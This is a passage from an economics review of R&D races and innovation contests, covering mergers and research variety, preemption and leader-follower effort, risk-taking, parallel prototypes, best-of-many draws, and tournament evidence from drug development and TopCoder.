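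An example with ten approaches, costing 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10, shows how a merger can reduce the chance of innovation in this model. A sole innovator earns 100. If nobody innovates, each firm earns 12 from the old technology when there are three firms and 32 when there are two. With three firms, an approach that nobody else is pursuing has a 10% chance of raising a firm's profit from 12 to 100, so it is worth 8.8, and the firms cover the eight cheapest approaches. If a merger leaves two firms, such an approach is worth only 6.8 because the old technology is more profitable, and the firms cover only the six cheapest. The chance of innovation therefore falls from 80% to 60%.

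Duplication falls as well. Before the merger, the firms run twelve projects, four of which repeat an approach another firm is already pursuing. Afterwards, they run nine, three of which are repeats. Letina proves more generally that a merger never increases variety or duplication unless it also makes the firms more efficient. Fiercer competition between a fixed number of firms, by contrast, raises variety and reduces duplication.

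Letina's motivating case is the proposed merger of Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman, which the US Department of Justice blocked in 1998. The merger would have cut the Department of Defense's suppliers of aircraft and electronic systems from three to two. Because the Department of Defense paid for most of the research, officials worried less about total spending than about losing a distinct source of ideas.

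Other assumptions can make a merger look better. Moraga-González, Motchenkova and Nevrekar (2022), in *Mergers and innovation portfolios*, study firms that divide their investment between projects of different profitability. In their model, a merger can reduce investment in the more profitable project and increase it in the alternative. This shift benefits consumers if firms also capture a larger share of the total benefit from the more profitable project than from the alternative.

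### Firms with only one shot

Arora and colleagues give a reason why a market of many small experimenters might explore fewer approaches than a market of a few large ones. Their model has two approaches, A and B. In one example, A has a 50% chance of being viable and B a 40% chance, and an experiment on a viable approach succeeds half the time. A single experiment therefore has a 25% chance of success on A and a 20% chance on B. One experiment on A is already under way, and a firm must choose which approach to test in a second experiment.

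The table shows how much the second experiment adds to the expected winnings of the firm that runs it, before costs, if the prize is 100.

| Second experiment | Same firm runs both | Separate firms split the prize if both succeed | Separate firms get nothing if both succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| On A | 12.5 | 18.75 | 12.5 |
| On B | 15.0 | 17.5 | 15.0 |

A firm that runs both experiments uses approach A for the first and B for the second, because a second success would earn it nothing more. A separate firm running the second experiment chooses A, because it still collects half the prize if both succeed. Two separate firms therefore have a 37.5% chance of at least one success, compared with 40% for one firm running both experiments, even though each of their experiments is more likely to succeed (25%, compared with an average of 22.5%).

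In the last column, which assumes Sah and Stiglitz's price war, a separate firm has the same incentives as a firm that runs both experiments, and chooses B. Arora and colleagues likewise find that one-shot firms switch to the less promising approach sooner when competition between successful firms destroys part of the prize. In this model, the number of firms affects the choice only because a firm can still profit when its rival also succeeds.

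### Evidence from drug development

Arora and colleagues tested the model on 49,866 drug projects that 3,845 firms started in 241 therapeutic classes between 1996 and 2023. They treat the biological target a drug acts on as the approach, and preclinical testing of a particular drug against that target as the implementation. A market is one therapeutic class in one year, and they analyze the 2,523 markets with at least two firms and two targets. They measure diversity by Shannon entropy, which is zero if all projects share a target and rises as projects spread more evenly over more targets.

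In markets where firms ran more experiments each, the experiments covered a wider range of targets. The paper's introduction gives the increase in diversity as 3.4 standard deviations for each extra experiment per firm, but its regression results imply only 0.76. The lower figure is more credible and also appears in Arora and colleagues' conference abstract from the same year. Even so, an extra experiment per firm is a big change, since the average was 1.2 and three-quarters of markets averaged 1.33 or less.

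More diverse markets were also more likely to have at least one project reach Phase 1, the first stage of human trials. In the paper's abstract, a one-standard-deviation increase in diversity raises this chance by 25.9 percentage points, while the introduction gives 20.3 points for "a higher level of diversity". The two figures seem to measure the same effect with different statistical controls. The regressions imply about 20 points without controls for market structure, 28 points after controlling for the numbers of firms, targets and projects, and 26 points after also controlling for new scientific discoveries and the age of the firms. The closing discussion attributes the 25.9 points to an extra experiment per firm, which does not match the abstract.

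As the model predicts, projects were slightly less likely to reach Phase 1 in markets where firms ran more of them. On average, 15.5% of a market's projects reached Phase 1, and the share was about 3 percentage points lower for each extra project per firm. This difference disappears in the smaller sample for which Arora and colleagues could control for new discoveries.

They had no experiment, natural or otherwise, that changed only the number of projects per firm. They argue that a hidden common cause, such as unusually promising science, would raise the success rate of individual projects as well as the chance of at least one success. That argument is weaker if the fall in individual success rates depends on which controls they use.

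Another problem is that the regressions control for both the number of projects and the number of firms, and the average number of experiments per firm is the first divided by the second. If the controls held both numbers exactly fixed, the average could not vary, so the estimate depends on the mathematical form of the controls.

Market size could also account for much of the link between diversity and success. Suppose every project has its own target and an independent 15.5% chance of reaching Phase 1. The chance of at least one success is 29% with two projects and 64% with six. Diversity rises from 0.69 to 1.79, so the chance of success rises by 32 percentage points per unit of diversity, close to the 33 points in the main regression. The controls for market size should remove some of this effect but may not remove all of it, because both diversity and the chance of success level off as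 projects are added.

Herding on targets also seems mild in these data, since the average market had 11.6 projects and 9.8 different targets. It looks more serious when Arora and colleagues group Alzheimer's targets into broader hypotheses. In 2007 and 2008, 18 firms started one Alzheimer's project each, and eight of those projects (44%) relied on beta-amyloid. Pfizer started six projects, and two of them (33%) relied on it. The comparison illustrates the model but is too small to test it well, because Pfizer's share would have been 50% if just one more of its six projects had relied on beta-amyloid.

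The evidence on new targets fits the herding model less well. In the model, one-shot firms, which run a single experiment in a market, choose the approach that everyone considers most promising. But among projects that began in 2005 or later, 54.9% of these firms' experiments used a target new to the therapeutic class, compared with 45.9% for firms with several experiments in the market. Arora and colleagues see the two kinds of firm as complementary, with one-shot firms introducing new targets and firms with several experiments exploring known but neglected ones.

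*The Case for Betting on Long Shots*, from Duke University's Fuqua School of Business, describes this as a division of labour between startups and large firms, but the data don't support that. Public companies, which stand in for large firms in the paper, ran only one experiment in a market 63.3% of the time, compared with 61.5% for private companies, and the two groups were about equally likely to try a new target.

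## How a lead changes effort, exit and risk-taking

In the models described so far, every firm that enters a race stays until someone wins. That is reasonable in a memoryless race, where no firm can be ahead. But if past research improves a firm's chances, one firm can lead, and its rivals may slow down, take more risks or quit. The number of firms still racing then depends partly on how the race is going.

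### How a small lead can end a race

Fudenberg and colleagues begin with two firms whose hazard rates rise with the time they have spent on research. Each firm either works at a fixed pace or leaves for good. One starts earlier, and the prize is large enough to support one firm to the end but not two. They prove that the later firm drops out at once, however short the head start. They call this ε-preemption because ε is the mathematical symbol for an arbitrarily small quantity.

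Suppose research costs 12 a year, cannot succeed in its first four years, and then has a hazard rate of 50% a year. The prize is 100, and the firms do not discount the future. A lone firm takes six years on average to succeed and expects a profit of 28. If a second firm starts a month later and both continue until one succeeds, the first expects to lose about 8 and the second about 12.

After about eight and a half months, the first firm has so little work left that it would profit from continuing even if its rival never quit. The second firm would not reach that point until four months later. In the meantime it would face a rival that was certain to stay, so it would have to leave and write off what it had spent. Because it can foresee this, it leaves at the start.

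By dropping out, the second firm gives up a 48% chance of winning. Fudenberg and colleagues stress that even a follower with a good chance of winning will leave the race if it has no prospect of becoming the favourite. In this example, though, both firms would stay if the prize were above 124.

A second firm's research would have brought the discovery forward by about a year, but that research never happens. The same reasoning suggests that if ten firms started at monthly intervals, nine would leave. The number of entrants can therefore be a poor guide to total effort.

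### How a follower can overtake

Preemption breaks down if the follower has a way to get ahead. In the second model Fudenberg and colleagues study, a firm must make a preliminary discovery before it can work on the final one. A firm with less experience may get lucky and finish the first stage sooner, and its rival may then quit. Depending on the costs and the prize, the follower leaves at the start, competes until a certain date, or stays until the leader completes the first stage early enough to drive it out. Overtaking becomes less valuable as time passes, because a leader with enough experience will continue even after its rival has passed it.

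In their third model, luck plays no part, but each firm sees its rival's progress only after a delay. In each period a firm can do nothing, advance one step, or advance two steps at more than twice the cost. The first to complete a given number of steps wins. A firm one step behind can catch up by moving two steps while the leader, unaware of this, moves one.

For example, suppose that moving one step in a period costs 4, moving two costs 12, and the prize is 100. If both firms have six steps to go, both work at full speed and finish in three periods. If one has six steps to go and the other has eight, the follower quits and the leader slows to one step per period, finishing in six. If the firms have five and six steps to go, neither firm's choice is predictable. The follower quits with a probability of 92% and otherwise moves two steps. The leader moves two steps 54% of the time, just often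 enough that the follower would make no profit on average by chasing it.

A larger prize keeps the firms competing over a longer stretch of the race, while faster information shortens that stretch. In Fudenberg and colleagues' model, halving the information delay also halves the largest gap at which a follower still competes, and as the delay approaches zero, the model returns to ε-preemption. When rivals can watch each other closely, therefore, only one may remain active in the race.

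In these models, progress is uneven over time even when the number of entrants is fixed. Firms research quickly and spend heavily while they are level. Once one gets well ahead, progress slows to the pace of a single firm with no competition.

### Whether the leader or the follower works harder

A firm that falls behind may reduce its effort rather than quit. Harris and Vickers (1987), in *Racing with Uncertainty*, study races in which each step takes a random amount of time and firms can vary their effort. They find that the leader works harder than the follower, and that both work harder as the gap narrows. Grossman and Shapiro (1987), in *Dynamic R&D Competition*, find the same pattern in a two-stage race.

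The earlier example with flow costs can show why. The prize is again 1, the discount rate is 10% a year and the hazard rate is the square root of yearly spending, but each firm must now succeed twice. Solving backwards from the end gives these efforts:

| Stages left | First firm's hazard rate per year | Second firm's hazard rate per year | Combined spending per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two each | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.06 |
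| One and two | 0.26 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| One each | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.26 |

In the middle row, the leader spends nearly five times as much as the follower because its next success would win the prize, while the follower's would only bring it level in an expensive contest. The follower has a 16% chance of winning, compared with 25% if it matched the leader's effort. If it catches up, combined spending triples, even though the number of firms is the same. *Racing Under Uncertainty* presents a continuous version of the Harris and Vickers model that allows for unequal players and has a similar discouragement effect in some cases.

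Harris and Vickers (1985), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, find that when progress doesn't depend on luck, the eventual winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival. Competition affects the winner only in the first stage, if at all.

In these models, the leader works harder because it is closer to the end. Doraszelski (2003), in *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation*, removes the stages and makes a firm's hazard rate the sum of two parts, one proportional to its current effort and the other dependent on its stock of knowledge. A firm with a large stock has a good chance of success each year without spending much, so it can reduce its effort. Doraszelski calls this the pure knowledge effect.

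Whether the leader or the follower spends more depends on the returns to knowledge. If the hazard rate rises in proportion to knowledge, or more slowly, the follower always spends more. If each unit of knowledge adds more than the last, a follower with little knowledge may spend less at first and try to catch up only once it has built up a stock. Doraszelski solved the model numerically for 1,458 sets of assumptions, half with proportional returns and half with increasing ones. The follower always spent more under proportional returns, but in only 13% of the cases with increasing returns.

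The follower's extra effort narrows the gap, but the leader remains more likely to win. In one example, the leader starts with one and a half times the stock of knowledge that both firms would eventually settle at, and the follower starts with none. The follower outspends the leader throughout but wins only 28% of the time, which helps explain why the leader can reduce its effort.

Doraszelski also finds that, with proportional returns and the firms' combined knowledge held constant, total spending is highest when one firm knows much more than the other, not when they are level. These results depend on a hazard rate that adds the effects of past knowledge and current effort, so knowledge can lead to success without any current effort. Doraszelski notes that if past knowledge helped only when combined with new effort, the leader would have more reason to keep working, and the pattern would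 shift back towards a growing lead.

The gap between leader and runner-up therefore tends to widen in models where research consists of stages that a firm must complete in order, and to narrow in models where knowledge accumulates with steady or diminishing returns.

### Why leaders play safe and followers gamble

A follower can also change the kind of research it does. *R&D Competition When Firms Choose Variance* (Cabral, 2003) gives conditions under which the leader in an endless race chooses a safe technology and the follower a risky one. Similarly, a sports team that is losing near the end of a game has little to lose by taking chances.

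A single round is enough to see the incentive. Two firms will release a product on the same date, and the better one wins. The leader is 2 points ahead. Each firm can choose a safe project or a risky one, both of which add 5 points on average. The result follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 for the safe project and 3 for the risky one. The table gives the follower's chance of winning:

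| | Follower plays safe | Follower gambles |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays safe | 8% | 26% |
| Leader gambles | 26% | 32% |

The follower does better by taking risks, and the leader by playing safe, whatever the other does. The follower gains from risk because it would probably lose anyway, so a very bad result leaves it little worse off than a mediocre one.

The follower's gamble makes the frontier's progress more uneven. The chance that the frontier jumps by more than 8 points rises from about one in 700 when both firms play safe to about one in 20 when the follower gambles. The frontier's average advance also rises, from 5.05 points to 5.5, because the leader's product remains available if the gamble fails. With ten such followers all gambling and the leader still playing safe, the chance of such a jump would be 39%. In this situation, adding competitors makes large jumps more common, contrary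 to the conjecture.

*Go For Broke or Play it Safe?* (Cabral and Anderson, 2004) models a continuing race between two firms whose choices affect the variance of the gap between them but not its average movement. Patient firms play safe when far enough ahead and take risks when far enough behind. The paper also gives a condition under which both firms gamble while they are close, so one soon becomes dominant.

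Both firms will want more variance only if their combined profits rise when they become unequal. For example, two equal firms might undercut each other and earn 10 each, while a clear leader would earn 50 and its rival nothing. A gamble that made each equally likely to become the leader would then be worth an expected 25 each. Close competition would therefore lead both to gamble, leaving one far ahead.

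The incentive to gamble also appears when firms can choose how much to invest. *Dynamic Patent Races with Risky Choices* finds that the leader in a two-stage race invests more, while the follower is more likely to take the riskier of two paths that require the same effort on average. The chance of a lucky breakthrough can also keep a follower in a race it would otherwise leave.

### Choosing a different path from the leader

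A follower gains nothing by copying the leader if the two then succeed or fail together. *Increasing Dominance With No Efficiency Effect* (Cabral, 2000) models this problem by giving each firm a fixed budget and a choice between two paths. Success moves a firm forward one step. Firms get the same result if they choose the same path and independent results if they don't.

A leader that is far enough ahead would lose more from being caught than it would gain from extending its lead. It therefore wants to take the same path as the follower, which would keep the gap unchanged, while the follower wants to take a different one. If the paths are equally promising, each firm chooses at random with equal odds, because its rival could exploit a predictable choice.

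Now suppose path A succeeds half the time and path B 40% of the time. The leader's position is worth 70 now, 80 if the leader gains a step and 50 if it loses one, and the follower's position is always worth 100 minus the leader's. In equilibrium, the leader takes A 80% of the time and the follower takes it 20% of the time. The follower accepts the less promising path because it is more likely to be alone there. As a result, the lead grows by an average of about one step every 17 rounds.

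The size of the effect depends on B's chance of success. If that chance were below one in three, both firms would always choose A in this example, and the gap would never change. If it were 48%, almost as good as A's, the lead would grow by only one step in about 400 rounds. Cabral's proof covers paths that are nearly equal, so this effect alone may be weak in the cases where it is proven to occur.

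The result also qualifies the earlier finding that competing teams choose projects that are too similar. Falling behind gives a team an added reason to choose a different project from its rival's. But the extra variety does little to advance the frontier here, since a follower two or more steps behind cannot pass the leader with one success.

Cabral considers the restriction to two players important, and compares the model to sailing. In a race between two boats, the leader "covers" the other by copying its moves. With more boats, the best strategy is much more complicated, because the leader cannot copy two rivals that go in different directions. So the number of competitors may matter in itself, even if their total effort stays the same.

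### How the division of prizes affects risk

Firms may also take more risk when none is behind, if the prizes reward it. In Whitmeyer's model of contests with several prizes, identical contestants can choose any probability distribution of results and are ranked by the results they achieve. Dividing a fixed sum of prizes more unequally makes their output higher on average and riskier.

This depends on the cost of good results. In Whitmeyer's model, each contestant chooses a probability distribution over levels of output. Each level has a value on an effort index, and each further unit of output adds no more to the index than the last. The contestant's cost depends on the average value of the index under the chosen distribution, and rises at least in proportion to that average. Reaching the highest output must also cost more than the whole prize fund.

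Take three contestants and let the expected cost of an output x be √x/10 of the prize fund. An output of 100 then costs the whole fund, and one of 25 costs half of it. Solving for the equilibrium under two ways of dividing the fund gives:

| | Winner takes everything | First gets two-thirds, second gets one-third |
|---|---|---|
| Average output | 20 | 15 |
| Median output | 6 | 11 |
| Average of the best output | 43 | 27 |

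Each contestant spends the same on average in both columns. With a single prize, most contestants produce less but a few produce far more, because only a very good result is worth the cost of producing it. If the cost instead rose with the square of output, the single prize would lower average output by 8% but still raise the best output by 7% on average.

A large gap between first and second prize can therefore produce larger leaps even if the number of firms and their spending stay the same. The contestants in this model choose once and never learn how their rivals are doing, so this effect is in addition to any risks that firms take because they have fallen behind.

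Whitmeyer's earlier result, that racing firms aim for breakthroughs sooner than would be best for them as a group, also depends on assumptions about costs. Each firm pays for its chance of having succeeded by every possible deadline, and the marginal cost of raising those chances does not fall as they rise. The marginal cost of immediate success must also exceed the prize. If marginal cost rises, each further speed-up is more expensive, which limits the acceleration but does not reverse it.

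### Evidence on followers

Doraszelski reviews several studies in which followers did not give up. Khanna (1995) found that makers of high-end computers tried to catch up after falling behind the technological frontier, and Lerner (1997) found that disk-drive firms behind the industry leader were more likely to innovate. These results count against a general rule that a small lead ends a race. They don't show that followers took more risk. Followers may also innovate more because it is easier to make improvements that others have already made.

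Doraszelski's best-known example is ambiguous. After the company Celera Genomics challenged the publicly funded Human Genome Project in 1998, the project moved its target for sequencing the genome from 2005 to 2003. But Celera had started as the underdog, so in this case the leader sped up in response to a challenger.

Laboratory experiments can control who is ahead. In *Racing with uncertainty: a patent race experiment*, Zizzo (2002) tested the multi-stage model of Harris and Vickers and found only limited support for it. Leaders did not invest more than followers unless the followers were far behind, and the race did not approach a monopoly as the gap widened. Level competitors invested more near the end, though this may be because investment generally tended to rise with progress.

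A more recent experiment, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), studied risk-taking. Pairs of people recruited online played rival companies in a technology race. In each round, both chose between Safe development, which moved them one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and brought a higher immediate payment. After the fifth round, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who had gone further won a prize of 100 units, worth £2, which tied players shared. But a winner who had chosen Unsafe could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback rose in proportion to the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

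In a race of average length, two players who always chose Safe would earn 59 units each. Two who always chose Unsafe would expect about 61 each if the maximum risk was 10%, but only 7 if it was 90%. Even so, from the second round onwards, players chose Unsafe 56% of the time when the maximum risk was either 60% or 90%, compared with 64% when it was 10%.

Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that players would be more cautious when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that their attitudes to risk, measured in a separate task, would predict their choices. The data supported neither prediction. The finding in the title came from a later, exploratory analysis of 2,888 decisions by 338 people in 172 pairs.

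That finding is fragile. When both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, each extra step of lead reduced the odds of choosing Unsafe by 26% (p = 0.048). Without a control for the player's first choice, the reduction was 21% and not statistically significant (p = 0.113). In a simpler model that estimates one effect of position for all situations, each step of lead instead raised the odds by 11%, which was also not statistically significant. The fuller model's coefficients also imply that after both players had chosen Unsafe, those who were further ahead were more likely to choose it again.

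The experiment is also an imperfect test of Cabral's prediction. His risky technology makes progress more variable, whereas Unsafe development always speeds it up and puts only the winner's earnings at risk. A follower might choose Unsafe development simply to keep up, and a leader might avoid it to protect a prize it already expected to win.

The rival's last move predicted a player's choice much better than position did. In the simpler model, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were 2.4 times as high if the rival had just chosen it. This suggests that players mostly matched each other's pace. If firms behave the same way, rivals will tend to speed up and slow down together, which would make the field's progress less even over time but keep the gap between them small.

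## Tournaments and the best of many parallel attempts

A tournament sets the date in advance, so extra competitors can affect only how good the best result is. A single organisation can also run several competing attempts. Scherer (2011), in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, recalls that in 1934 the chemical company DuPont made 81 compounds in the search that led to nylon and chose five for further experiments. The US government likewise began its atomic bomb programme by funding five methods of producing the explosive material, and carried four of them into production.

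### Running several designs at once

In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (1959), a study for the research institute RAND, Nelson gave the US Air Force a rule for when to start several rival designs. The case for doing so is clearest when the Air Force wants a large advance, doesn't know which design will work best, and can build prototypes at a small fraction of the cost of the whole system.

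Nelson illustrated parallel attempts in a 1961 article, which Scherer retells, with the example of a fighter aircraft. A prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. There is a 40% chance that the design proves good, in which case finishing it takes another $50 million and 20 months. Otherwise, finishing it takes another $100 million and 50 months. The Air Force builds several prototypes at the same time, picks a good one if there is one, and drops the others.

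| Prototypes | Chance that none is good | Expected cost ($ million) | Expected time (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 90 | 58 |
| 2 | 36% | 88 | 51 |
| 3 | 22% | 91 | 46 |
| 5 | 8% | 104 | 42 |

A second prototype saves the Air Force both time and money, because it often avoids an expensive development. Further prototypes save more time but add to the total cost. If each month of delay costs $1 million, three prototypes are best.

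Scherer objects that Nelson left out the option of building prototypes one after another and stopping at the first good one. Building up to three this way lowers the expected cost to $80 million but raises the expected time to 66 months. If each month of delay costs $1 million, this is still worse than building three at once.

How many approaches to pay for depends mostly on the value of success. In *Time-Cost Tradeoffs in Uncertain Empirical Research Projects*, Scherer (1966) values each extra approach by the chance that it alone succeeds, as Sah and Stiglitz later did. In one of Scherer's later simulations, each approach costs $1,000 and has a 1% chance of success, and a success brings in $25,000 a year until year 25. If all the work must happen in the first year, the most profitable plan tries 108 approaches and has a 66% chance of at least one success. If the work can be spread over four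 years and stop at the first success, the most profitable plan allows for up to 264 approaches and has a 93% chance of success. Most of the extra profit comes from adding a second round.

In these examples any success is as good as any other. Results usually differ in quality, and then the number of attempts also affects how good the best result is likely to be.

### The best of many draws

Suppose each attempt independently produces a random result, and only the best counts. If F(x) is the chance that a single result falls below x, the chance that the best of n results falls below x is F(x)ⁿ. Ten times as many attempts can typically reach a result that is ten times as rare. How much better that result is depends on the tail of the distribution, meaning how quickly results become less likely as they get larger.

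Three distributions show the range of possibilities:

- In a normal distribution, or bell curve, the tail thins out faster and faster. Results here have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
- In an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, the chance of exceeding x is e^(−x). Every extra 2.3 points makes a result ten times as rare.
- In a Pareto distribution with exponent 3, the chance of exceeding x is 1/x³, starting from x = 1. Doubling a result makes it eight times as rare, however large it already is. This is a *heavy tail*, in which very large outcomes are common enough to dominate totals and records.

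| Distribution | Attempts | Average best result | Standard deviation of the best | Average margin over the runner-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 10 | 1.54 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Normal | 100 | 2.51 | 0.43 | 0.36 |
| Exponential | 10 | 2.93 | 1.24 | 1.00 |
| Exponential | 100 | 5.19 | 1.28 | 1.00 |
| Pareto | 10 | 2.95 | 1.97 | 0.98 |
| Pareto | 100 | 6.29 | 4.26 | 2.10 |

When results are normally distributed, adding competitors makes the best result easier to predict and narrows the winner's lead over the runner-up, as the conjecture holds. Extremely high results are so rare in a normal distribution that the best of a hundred attempts tend to land close together.

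If results are exponentially distributed with mean 1, the best result keeps improving as attempts are added, but its standard deviation hardly changes. Relative to the mean, the standard deviation therefore falls, from 1 for a single attempt to 0.25 for a hundred. The winner's average margin over the runner-up is exactly 1 for any number of attempts, because the exponential distribution is memoryless, as with waiting times under a constant hazard rate. Once a result has passed the runner-up, the additional distance follows the same exponential distribution.

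When results follow a Pareto distribution, more attempts raise the expected best result but don't make it more predictable. The relative spread of the best result is 0.58 for one attempt, 0.67 for ten and 0.68 for a hundred. The winner's margin over the runner-up grows in proportion to the best result, and the winner is on average 50% better whether there are two attempts or a thousand.

The returns from innovation look heavy-tailed. According to Scherer, the most profitable tenth of innovations account for between 48% and 93% of total profits, depending on the sample. In the Pareto example, the top tenth would account for only 22%. A Pareto distribution would need an exponent of about 1.5 to reach even 48%, and at that exponent the standard deviation is infinite. Scherer finds that a lognormal distribution usually fits the data best. Its tail is thinner than any Pareto tail, but it can still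 produce enormous differences in returns.

To show how large the best payoff can be, Scherer simulated throwing darts at a board with 100 payoffs, each equal to $1,000 times ten to the power of a normal draw. Over 40 such boards, the highest payoff ranged from $58,010 to $1,065,124 and averaged $334,532, nearly half the average total of a board's 100 payoffs. The formula implies a long-run mean of about $14,200 per payoff, but Scherer's 4,000 payoffs had a mean of only $7,032 because too few of the rare, huge ones had turned up. Someone who judged a research field with these payoffs by its first 4,000 projects would therefore have undervalued it by about half.

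The choice of scale matters here, as it does in measuring lumpiness. Scherer's payoffs follow a bell curve when counted in powers of ten, and on that scale more attempts make the highest payoff more predictable. The logarithm of a Pareto result follows an exponential distribution, so the spread of the best result, measured in doublings, stays about the same as attempts are added. A field could therefore look erratic to an investor counting dollars and fairly regular to an engineer counting doublings of performance.

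These figures assume that attempts are independent, but herding makes them less so. Suppose half the variance of each normally distributed result comes from an idea that every attempt shares. The best of a hundred then averages 1.77 instead of 2.51, and its standard deviation is 0.77 instead of 0.43. More attempts could not bring the standard deviation below 0.71, the uncertainty about the shared idea.

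The number of firms does not enter these calculations. On average, the best of a hundred independent attempts is equally good whether one laboratory makes them all or a hundred laboratories make one each. The number of firms could still matter by affecting how hard each one tries.

### How rivals affect each other's effort

Tournament theory began as a study of pay. *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts* (Lazear and Rosen, 1981) showed that paying workers by rank can be as efficient as paying them for what they produce, if they are indifferent to risk. Ranking can also suit research sponsors, who can't easily check how hard contractors are working but can compare the finished designs and reward the best.

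In Taylor's model of a research tournament, each firm can pay for one random draw per period until the deadline, and then submits its best result. Fullerton, Linster and colleagues (1999) explain in *Acquisition Reform* that a firm's best strategy is to stop drawing once it has a result above some threshold. Taylor argued that sponsors should limit entry, because each researcher's effort falls as the number of contestants rises.

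Ozdenoren and Erkurt point out that Taylor's derivation is mistaken because it leaves out one of the two effects of an extra rival. They credit Brookins, Usvitskiy and Taylor (2026) with finding the same omission independently. An extra rival makes each firm less likely to win, which discourages it from paying for more draws. But a middling result that would probably beat one rival will seldom beat nine, so a firm with such a result has more reason to try again. The second effect is stronger when draws are cheap.

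Suppose each draw costs 1% of the prize and nobody can make more than five. Solving the corrected model gives:

| Players | A player stops on reaching | Average draws per player | Average draws in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | the top 6.8% | 4.4 | 9 |
| 10 | the top 3.3% | 4.7 | 47 |
| 20 | the top 4.2% | 4.6 | 92 |
| 50 | the top 48% | 2.0 | 100 |

Players become choosier as the field grows to about ten, then less choosy as it grows further. In a field of fifty, they settle for almost any result in the better half. Increasing the field from two players to twenty multiplies the number of attempts by ten, but the next thirty players add only eight attempts in total, because the players' combined spending has reached the value of the prize. Taylor's conclusion therefore holds for very large fields, but not for the first few entrants.

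If players can instead draw as often as they like, their total averages 100 draws at this cost, whatever their number, as in the earlier example. If results are exponential, the best averages 5.41 with two players, 5.23 with ten and 5.19 with a hundred. Its standard deviation rises from 1.12 to 1.24 and then 1.28. Extra competitors make the outcome slightly worse and less predictable, even though the average number of attempts is the same. Two players each keep drawing until they get a result in the top 2%, so they make more attempts when they are unlucky and fewer when they are lucky. A hundred players make one draw each and keep the result. This is the advantage that Scherer found in working in series instead of all at once.

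Ozdenoren and Erkurt conclude that a planner who can choose both the prize and the number of players wants only two players if search is unlimited. If time limits the number of draws and results have a heavy tail, more players can be better. They suggest that this fits Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that backed several COVID-19 vaccine candidates in parallel. This is only an illustration, since a government in a pandemic has other reasons to back several candidates.

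Fullerton and McAfee (1996), in *Auctioning Entry into Tournaments*, also favor admitting only two firms, but by a different argument. They let firms differ in their costs and argue that additional rivals weaken everyone's incentives. The sponsor wants the two most capable firms, and can select them by auctioning the places and making every bidder pay its bid, win or lose.

Fullerton and colleagues tested Taylor's model in a laboratory with 103 people, most of them students, who paid to draw random numbers between 0 and 999. The highest number in each group won a prize. Most people followed some stopping rule, but their thresholds varied widely. The average winning number was close to the prediction. In two-period contests, groups drew fewer numbers than predicted. In longer contests with several competitors, they drew as many as predicted or more, because the most eager players had time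 to make up for the reluctant ones. Real competitors may therefore be less easily discouraged than the model implies, at some cost to themselves.

### When luck has a heavy tail

In Taylor's model, effort means buying more draws. *The Shape of Luck and Competition in Tournaments* (Drugov and Ryvkin, 2019) instead uses Lazear and Rosen's model, in which each player's result is effort plus luck. A little more effort then helps a player only if it breaks a near tie for first place. The number of rivals affects effort by changing how likely near ties are, and this effect again depends on the tail of the distribution of luck.

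The next table applies their formula to the three distributions of luck used above. The cost of effort is assumed to rise with the square of effort, and the total effort of two players is set to 1.

| Players | Normal luck | Exponential luck | Pareto luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 2.7 | 1.0 | 0.63 |
| 100 | 4.4 | 1.0 | 0.30 |

In all three columns, each player tries less hard as the field grows. With normal luck, total effort still rises because there are more players. With Pareto luck, a hundred players together put in less than a third as much effort as two. The winner of a large heavy-tailed contest usually wins by so much that slightly more effort from anyone else would have made no difference.

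A heavy tail thus makes each additional attempt more valuable, since any attempt might produce a huge success, but it also reduces the effort behind every attempt. Sponsors can respond by changing the prizes. Drugov, Ryvkin and Zhang (2024), in *Tournaments with a Standard*, find that giving everything to the winner produces the most effort when luck has a light-tailed distribution, such as the normal. When the distribution has a heavy tail, like the Pareto, the sponsor does better to set a minimum standard and reward everyone who meets it equally, so that the players no longer compete with each other.

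*Innovation Contests, Open Innovation, and Multiagent Problem Solving* (Terwiesch and Xu, 2008) models both the loss of effort and the gain from parallel attempts, and finds that either can be larger. Korpeoglu (2015) argues that open entry is the right choice more often than earlier theorists thought, because more entrants also raise the expected performance of the runner-up, so anyone who wants to win has to do better.

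### Evidence from software contests

*Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests* (Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani, 2011) measured the two effects on TopCoder, a platform where programmers compete to solve problems. In its regular contests, several hundred people had 75 minutes to write programs for the same three problems. Software then scored the programs for correctness and speed of submission. TopCoder divided the entrants into rooms of up to 20, who competed for rank and any prize money within their own room.

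This arrangement comes close to an experiment. Rooms working on the same problem differed in size, mainly because entrants do not arrive in multiples of 20 and some who register do not show up. Boudreau and colleagues compared rooms within each problem, adjusting for competitors' skill ratings. Their data cover 645 problems between 2001 and 2007, giving 9,661 combinations of a room and a problem.

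They also sorted the problems by uncertainty. About half drew on a single field, such as geometry or sorting, and usually had a standard solution. The others combined several fields. One of these was to calculate the chance that a basketball team would score against opponents who might interfere. Of the 338 people who opened it, 47 solved it, and one participant wrote that "almost everybody solved it differently", which is roughly what we would expect from independent approaches.

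The table gives the estimated change in score for each additional competitor in a room:

| Problems | Average score | Best score in the room |
|---|---|---|
| All | −4.6 | −0.9 |
| One field | −8.1 | −5.5 |
| Several fields | −2.3 | +2.2 |

The average score fell by about 1.6% of a typical score for each extra rival. The fall was much the same in contests without prize money. It also appeared in the scores programs received before rivals could attack them, so it doesn't simply reflect a larger number of attackers. Boudreau and colleagues attribute the fall to lower effort. Since everyone had the same 75 minutes, lower effort would have to mean less concentration, which the study couldn't observe.

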